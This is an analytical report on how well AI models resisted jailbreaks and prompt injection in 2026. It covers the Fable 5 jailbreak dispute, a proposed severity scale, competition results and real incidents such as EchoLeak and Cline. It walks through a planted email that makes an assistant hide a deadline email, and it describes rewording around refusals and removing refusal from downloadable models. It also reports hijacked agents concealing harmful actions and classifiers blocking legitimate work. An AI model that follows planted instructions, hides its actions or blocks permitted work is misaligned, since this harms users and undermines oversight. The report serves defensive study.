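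The two Fable 5 rows show that hours of testing are not comparable between groups of testers. Bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI's specialists had a significant partial success within hours. A large total of failed hours may mean that many people tried familiar ideas. The time a strong team needs to succeed is more informative, although it still depends on that team's tools and access.

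Success rates have also fallen. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That reduced the share of requests not refused to about a fifth of what it had been. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra also held up better in long tasks. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training of the model itself. In the real product, the remaining 8.5% would still have to get past the classifiers. But OpenAI chose the test, and the results can't show how Astra would fare against an attacker who adapted to the model.

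In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Yet on OpenAI's test, the Sol model itself failed to refuse 41% of jailbreak requests. The tests differed, but the most likely explanation is that Sol's classifiers stopped much of what its refusals missed.

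The newest models from different developers still differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using both one-message attacks and longer conversations. In November 2026, its estimates for chemical weapons requests were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The estimate for Gemini 4 Neon on biological weapons was 6.2%. Even at 1.4%, an attacker who can keep trying without losing their account could eventually succeed. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, tested 39 models and found none that performed as well under jailbreak attack as in ordinary use.

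### The cost in harmless requests

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index that credits models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test. The index includes a test of whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used.

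False positives are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose the figure was 4% and one session in 10,000 was malicious. Of a million sessions, 40,000 would be flagged and 100 would be malicious, so even if the safeguards caught every attacker, 99.75% of flagged sessions would be harmless.

How much safeguards disrupt legitimate use also depends on the subject. The 2026 Constitutional Classifiers could refuse as little as 0.05% of traffic partly because few people have an innocent reason to ask for the details of a chemical weapon. Finding software flaws, by contrast, is everyday work for the people who fix them. In biology, Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a narrow list of weapons questions was enough, so for the time being it sent most requests to Opus 4.8. Asking about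 jailbreaks can trigger the safeguards too. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the classifier switched a conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during a search for recent research on the subject.

OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's extra checks might also slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Such interruptions matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a person can rephrase a question in seconds, while an agent working overnight may stop halfway through a job. But OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol and handles unsafe ones better. Better training can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving a classifier's threshold only reduces one kind by increasing the other.

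### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users can then run the model on their own machines without classifiers, accounts or monitoring. The developer can't withdraw or repair those copies after someone finds a jailbreak.

A downloaded model still has its refusal training, but users can remove it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 downloadable chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern in each model's activations. Suppressing the pattern stopped the models from refusing and did little damage to their other abilities. Users can also retrain a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

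A sturdier approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject. They could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt, which limits the protection for an agent that can search the web. The approach also seems hard to apply to cybersecurity, since a model that knows nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer.

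Downloadable models also make the safeguards on commercial models less effective. Attackers can practise on them without being noticed, and a guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* in September 2026 described jailbreaks that worked on small downloadable models and transferred directly to leading commercial systems. Even a perfect safeguard on a commercial model can withhold only the capabilities that the best downloadable model lacks. Much of the argument about Fable 5 was about how large that difference in capability was.

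### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. The evidence was screenshots showing answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

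Anthropic disputed this, telling SecurityWeek in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. It also argued that getting a model past its refusals is a known weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. On this view, Pliny had bypassed the model's refusals but not the whole system. That is a fair reading if Anthropic's account of the answers is right, but it also implies that refusal training alone would not have been enough.

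Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to government action. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When it refused to review the code, they got around the refusal by asking it to fix the code instead. Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, wrote in a post Willison quoted that the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic later said that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

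On the evening of 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, and it issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner".

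Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow and complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

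More than 100 security professionals made a related case in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Moussouris, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. SC Media reported that they called models like Fable 5 "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also considered secure code review a defensive task, and said that attackers could get similar help from GPT-5.5, other Claude models or Kimi, a downloadable Chinese model. A ban on Fable 5 would therefore take a tool away from defenders without stopping attackers.

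Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. She told a journalist that Anthropic was not paying her. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

Anthropic's tests support the experts' main factual claim. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anyone with access to these models and the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, which makes it more credible than most claims a company makes in its own defence.

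The comparison can't show whether the same rewording would have led Fable 5 to a flaw that no other model could find, because the researchers used flaws that they already knew about or had planted themselves. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. That is true of the outputs in the report, but the government had reason to ask what else it might expose. A few more days of testing on harder code could have helped to answer that, and would have been a more proportionate first step than cutting off every user.

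The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Bove (2026) described the result as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Anthropic also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say that the centre had verified the 99% figure, although Resilient Cyber interpreted the statement that way.

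The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a problem of the kind Moussouris had predicted. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. For the behaviour in the Amazon report, the change therefore made Fable 5 less convenient for programmers without hindering attackers much. The classifier might be more useful if the same wording could also have got Fable 5 to do something more dangerous.

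### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier, but only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them, so an attacker can use the same technique at every stage of an operation.

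Anthropic classified the Amazon technique as minor, but its own list of blocked activities complicates that classification. Anthropic considers finding flaws that other tools can already find low-risk, but it considers developing exploits high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The exploit demonstration therefore looks minor in terms of what it added to an attacker's options, but the system's failure to enforce the rule against generating exploits looks more serious.

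In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that gives priority to what an attacker gains. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
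- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and an elementary database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

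Anthropic explains the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of computers, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. A jailbreak that made a model find the same flaw today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects it.

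Under this rule, the Amazon demonstration would also score CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The technique was very easy to use and soon became famous, but those factors count only after a jailbreak has shown some capability gain.

### Whether existing tools are the right comparison

Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense because a safeguard prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere, and blocking help that everyone already has mainly burdens defenders. The rule would also have given the government a specific question to ask in June, namely which other models could do the same thing.

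But the comparison makes each developer's score depend on the others. Suppose one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. If its jailbroken output counts as an available tool, then a jailbreak that extracts the same help from a careful competitor's model would score zero, even though the competitor's safeguards have failed just as badly as before. This is a practical concern, because FAR.AI found that attackers could break two of the four leading models it tested for under $300 each. Over time, as companies caught up with one another, capabilities that now seem alarming would no longer register on the scale.

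The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had already called the choice of baseline "an open question" in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) observed that a capability that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice. A capability can become routine for the reassuring reason that defenders have repaired the flaws it exploits, as many have with Log4Shell. It can also become routine because attackers everywhere have acquired it and defenders haven't caught up. A comparison with available tools gives both situations the same low score.

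The word "available" can also hide differences in time and expert effort. Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but one may do it in minutes across thousands of programs while the other needs an expert to sort good results from bad. The draft partly accounts for this by assigning a higher capability gain to output that saves experts significant time. Assessors would need to compare the models across thousands of programs, because a demonstration on a few known flaws is too small to show the difference.

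The scale is therefore a reasonable guide to how urgently to respond to a particular jailbreak, but a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. A three-word request that gets past a classifier is a bad sign for the classifier even if the answer is harmless, because the developer may rely on similar safeguards for a more capable model next year. Publishing separate ratings for the breach and the harm, with the date and the tools used for comparison, would let readers see both how serious the breach was and how much harm it could cause.

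A count of jailbreaks is of little use without severity ratings. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, announced in June 2026 that it already had eleven when the Fable 5 jailbreak made headlines. Readers can't tell from that count whether all eleven were harmless or several were emergencies.

### Who writes the scale

Anthropic is drafting the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also develop AI models. OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed such a system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

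Developers know things that scoring requires, such as what each model can do and which techniques their classifiers already stop. They also benefit from low scores, which may now help decide whether a government takes a product off the market. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring the flaws in their own products and would prefer an independent standards body. Its author helped found one of the alternatives, a rating project at the security non-profit OWASP.

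The conflict of interest affects how developers handle reports of jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to these reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies and so has better access than most outsiders. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic gave people a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

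CNAS proposes that government agencies do the assessment. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies, and judge how widely it works, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could obtain it. This would remove the developers' influence over the result, but people could still dispute the baseline, since CNAS also treats "already-available capabilities" as less severe. And in June the government itself acted before anyone had published a comparison.

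CNAS also asks whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, throughout a conversation or over a long task in which the model acts by itself. This question matters for agents but is not one of the four points on Anthropic's scale. Resilient Cyber similarly objects that a score for the technique alone ignores the setting. The score would be the same whether the technique drew an embarrassing answer from a customer-service chatbot or turned an agent against the live company systems it controls.

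## How well models and filters now resist prompt injection

### One attack, step by step

An attacker can hijack an email assistant by sending its user an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the email looks like ordinary marketing but contains instructions meant for the assistant. When the user later asks the assistant whether anything urgent has come in, the model requests the contents of the inbox, and the software around it adds the emails, including the attacker's, to the context.

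The user's question and the attacker's text are now in the same sequence of tokens. The attacker's text tells the assistant to mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model treats this as part of its job, it outputs a request to mark that email as read, and the software carries it out because the user has allowed the assistant to manage the inbox. The model then writes a normal-looking summary of the other emails. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant.

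Developers try to break this chain at several points. They train the model to disregard instructions in emails, and they mark emails as untrusted so that the model can tell whose words it is reading. A probe can check the email before the model acts on it, and a classifier can check the model's request before the software carries it out. All of these defenses are difficult here because the email mentions nothing forbidden and an assistant that manages an inbox routinely marks emails as read.

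### Training the model to ignore the attacker

A developer can tell a model not to obey instructions in emails, but the model will follow that rule only if it has been trained to. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one training method. The researchers planted instructions in the material that a model reads during example tasks, then trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them. The model learns to use the facts in a document while ignoring any instructions in it.

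This training depends on the quality of its example attacks, and people are slow to invent new ones. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that specialises in attacking other models. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and earned rewards for successful attacks. OpenAI's earlier models proved highly vulnerable to it, and the company then used it to train GPT-5.6. Such training must also reward the defending model for finishing the user's task, because it could otherwise avoid every injection by ignoring everything it reads.

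OpenAI published the results in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Its indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, files and tool results, succeeded 3.77% of the time. Indirect attacks probably succeed more often because a planted instruction can look like information the agent needs for its task, while a user who contradicts the developer creates an obvious conflict.

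Marking untrusted content requires no retraining. The best-known version is Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024. It puts special markers around a document, inserts an unusual character between its words or encodes the whole text, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked that way. The marks help the model recognize where the text came from but can't make it ignore the instructions there. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past Spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

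### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Other defences work outside the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two that the company uses in its agents. Prompt injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a flag adds a message to the context, which warns the model that the text may be an attempt at manipulation and reminds it what the user asked for.

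Auto mode is meant to let an agent continue without asking its user to approve each step. It combines these probes with a safety classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. In Claude Code, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the tool results. An attacker's text can therefore influence the classifier only through the agent's actions.

The probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions, so according to Anthropic, an attack has to defeat each independently. But some attacks are hard for both to catch. The probes might let the marketing email through because its instructions resemble ordinary office correspondence, and the classifier might allow the action because marking an email as read is usually harmless. The two are more likely to stop an attack with a conspicuous goal, such as sending a folder of private files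 to an unknown address.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest published test of this kind of attack, a competition organized with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker could write one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to make the agent take.

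To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent both take the harmful action and conceal it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded whether the agent's final reply revealed it. Participants succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in total, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, participants succeeded at least once in 13 against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

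Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often attackers controlled the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action in 23.7% of cases, so it must have taken it in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. A user who read every reply would have had a chance to notice the three-quarters of cases that Opus 4.5 didn't hide. For an unsupervised agent, the relevant figure is the rate of all harmful actions, hidden or not, because the damage is done before anyone reads the reply.

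More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success rates was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Larger Claude models did resist attacks better than smaller ones. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model affects its resistance more than its general ability does.

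The team also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the strongest model can therefore expect to break most of the rest. One template, which presents the whole interaction as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

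The most successful strategy overall was to imitate the model's private reasoning. This fits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that the style of a text can affect a model more than the tag that marks its source. But the organisers had switched off extended reasoning for most models, so the strategy may work differently on models that reason before acting.

### The benchmark built from the competition

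Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Attacks from the round in early 2026 became the benchmark that replaced the older Agent Red Teaming test. Its attacks are ones that worked on several models. Anthropic reported these results in July:

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
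|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so one try at Sol was more likely to work than 15 tries at Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some, so the setup didn't favour Anthropic. OpenAI later published a worse figure for Sol, 27.0%, on a larger set of attacks from the same competitions, which also makes it unlikely that Anthropic's test was unfair to Sol.

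The table ranks OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from the company's own test. With GPT-Red as the attacker, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On the benchmark, Luna is the weakest by a wide margin, yet a buyer who relied on OpenAI's figures would have chosen it. OpenAI had trained these models against GPT-Red, so its test partly measured how well they had learned to resist that particular attacker, whereas people in a competition try other kinds of attack.

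### Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing

The benchmark combines several kinds of work, but an agent's resistance depends heavily on its task. Anthropic also tested its models in each of three settings against attackers that refine their attempts. In coding and computer use, Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario. In browsing, professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and each scenario had ten attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning, with the number of scenarios broken at least once in brackets.

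| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Computer use, no safeguards | Browsing, no safeguards | Browsing with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

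Attacks on Opus 5 succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the risk from a persistent attacker differs considerably between the two. In coding, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), and those successes were spread across a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all the successes came from one scenario. Running a coding agent on files from strangers is therefore riskier than the 0.56% suggests, because an attacker who keeps trying has a fair chance of finding a way in.

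The probes also helped more in coding than in computer use. In coding, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to four. In computer use, they cut the rate from 0.54% to 0.25%, but the number of broken scenarios stayed the same. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, the rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. This may be because an agent using a graphical interface sees the attacker's text in a screenshot, among buttons and menus that also contain instructions for people.

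Auto mode made the biggest difference in browsing, where it reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. The Decoder reported the result under the optimistic headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, however, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of such scenarios. That may be good enough for an operator whose agent visits a few familiar websites, but it is a weak guarantee for one whose agent opens thousands of pages a day, if attackers have reason to target it.

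Models' own resistance to prompt injection has improved unevenly. Mythos 5 was among the most capable models available in July, and in coding it resisted attacks about as well as Sonnet 5. But in browsing without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Switching off extended reasoning in Opus 4.8 more than doubled the attack success rate in coding, to 17.44%, but nearly halved it in browsing, to 17.8%. An operator can't assume that a model will be safer for a particular job because it is newer, more capable or reasons for longer.

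Safeguards outside the model provided nearly all of Mythos 5's protection in the browser. That is reassuring about auto mode, which stopped attacks that often fooled the model. But anyone who connects the same model to a browser with their own software, without those safeguards, gets an agent that attackers compromised in 71 of 129 scenarios.

### The models released since July

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement in September. In the company's own test of indirect attacks, the success rate fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra, or to about one-eighteenth. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or to about a third. Part of the gap between these reductions arises because rates within 15 attempts don't shrink in proportion to rates for one attempt. But OpenAI had again trained the model against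 GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's benchmark is the better guide to how Astra would resist attackers it wasn't trained against.

Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Anthropic used 1,130 from the first round. Sol's scores, 27.0% on the larger set and 20.0% on the smaller, allow a rough conversion. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion, it would be about 6% on the smaller set, three times the rate for Opus 5. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic's figure is for the model alone.

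In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task found a simulated message board full of posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs, although GPT-Red's indirect attacks had succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke the behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. But the result shows that a model that resists one set of attacks can still fail in a situation the set doesn't cover.

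Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did better on the Gray Swan benchmark than any earlier Claude model. But the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. That finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not from an injection test, but an attacker could try to exploit the weakness by writing that the user has already approved an action.

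Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but the summary lists as an exception that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions.

The exception may be text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists such text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. If that is the weakness, it is hard to defend against, because ranking instructions by source doesn't help with pasted text and a probe that inspects tool results wouldn't cover it. Until an operator has tested this, the sensible precaution is to have the agent open documents as files instead of letting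 people paste them in.

By December these were no longer the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out the same month. The September rates can't be assumed to hold for the newer models, because even Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released at about the same time, had rates in browsing that differed by a factor of about 30.

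### What the published figures leave out

Developers publish much more about prompt injection than they did a year ago. As recently as early 2026, VentureBeat reported that only Anthropic gave detailed numbers. But the figures companies choose to publish don't always describe the products people use.

Anthropic's browser test used Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork always runs with probes, and users can add auto mode. Anthropic reported results with no safeguards, which no Cowork user has, and with auto mode, which only some have. It didn't report results with probes alone, so users without auto mode can't tell from the test how safe Cowork is. With probes alone, the attack success rate is presumably between zero and 3.70% for Opus 5, and could be anywhere up to 29.7% for Mythos 5.

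OpenAI's figures are harder to apply to a particular job. The 99.79% is an average over all attacks, and OpenAI doesn't report in how many scenarios at least one attack succeeded. The benchmark result combines coding, tool use and computer use, so the average could hide a weakness like that of Mythos 5 in the browser. OpenAI does compare its own test with an outside one for the same two models, and other developers should do the same.

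Many of the usable figures for Google's models come from outsiders. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed an attack success rate of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of the five models on the list. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 10.7%. These rates can't be compared directly with the developers' own figures, because the attacks and settings differ. Anthropic's results for later models without safeguards ranged from under 1% to 31.5%, depending on the model and the setting.

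### Attacks outside the laboratory

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and leak confidential material through a web address that the employee's software opened automatically. The email got past Microsoft's injection filter because its author phrased it as advice to a human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

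Claude Cowork had a similar problem soon after its release in January 2026. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in a document could make it send a user's files to an attacker. VentureBeat reported that the attack worked again when they repeated it on Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model and had the lowest attack success rate in the competition. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison thought was unfair to ask of people who aren't programmers.

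Both of those were demonstrations, but an attack on Cline, a popular coding assistant, caused real damage in February 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on their public project page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a report with instructions in its title could make the agent run an outsider's code, which opened a route to the passwords used to publish new versions of Cline. Soon after Khan described the flaw, someone who had apparently used the same route published an unauthorised version. About 4,000 people downloaded it in the eight hours or so before the developers withdrew it. It installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on their computers. OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, but the attacker could have installed any other program.

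Nobody knows how common successful attacks are. A hijacked agent may hide what it did, as in the competition, and companies have little reason to announce attacks that outsiders haven't noticed. Attempts are better documented. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers described monitoring links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Over 60 days, they found 31 companies using more than 50 different prompts to try to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

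Those companies were mostly ordinary businesses looking for publicity, and Microsoft counted the attempts without measuring how many worked. Still, the count shows that planting instructions for AI assistants has become a marketing technique as well as a criminal one. Documented thefts and break-ins remain few compared with the number of people who use agents. It isn't clear from the available evidence whether this is because the defences work, because criminals still have easier methods, or because most successful attacks go unnoticed.

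### Why low test rates and real breaches can coexist

A success rate of 0.5% means that most of the texts attackers tried failed, but a text that has worked once can be much more likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half succeeded again. A sensible attacker tests texts in private and uses only one that worked, so the success rate across all attempts doesn't measure the risk to victims.

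Scale also matters. If a million agents each read one planted text and 0.2% of them were hijacked, the rate for a single attempt at Opus 5 on the benchmark, 2,000 agents would be hijacked. Some tasks are much easier to exploit than others, so the hijacks would probably not be spread evenly, but the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which agents will be hijacked.

A product's security also depends on more than its model. The Cline attack succeeded because an agent that read messages from strangers could run code on a system connected to the project's publishing passwords. A more resistant model would have made the attack harder, but this setup allowed a single mistake to do serious damage. Many products also run on older or cheaper models than the ones in the headlines, and the difference in resistance can be large, as the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol show.

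Finally, attackers can choose methods that the tests don't include. Auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios. Rehberger's attack on the same model in Claude Code reportedly succeeded 80% of the time with auto mode on. That attack contained no planted command for a probe to find. Both results can be correct, because they come from different attacks on different products.

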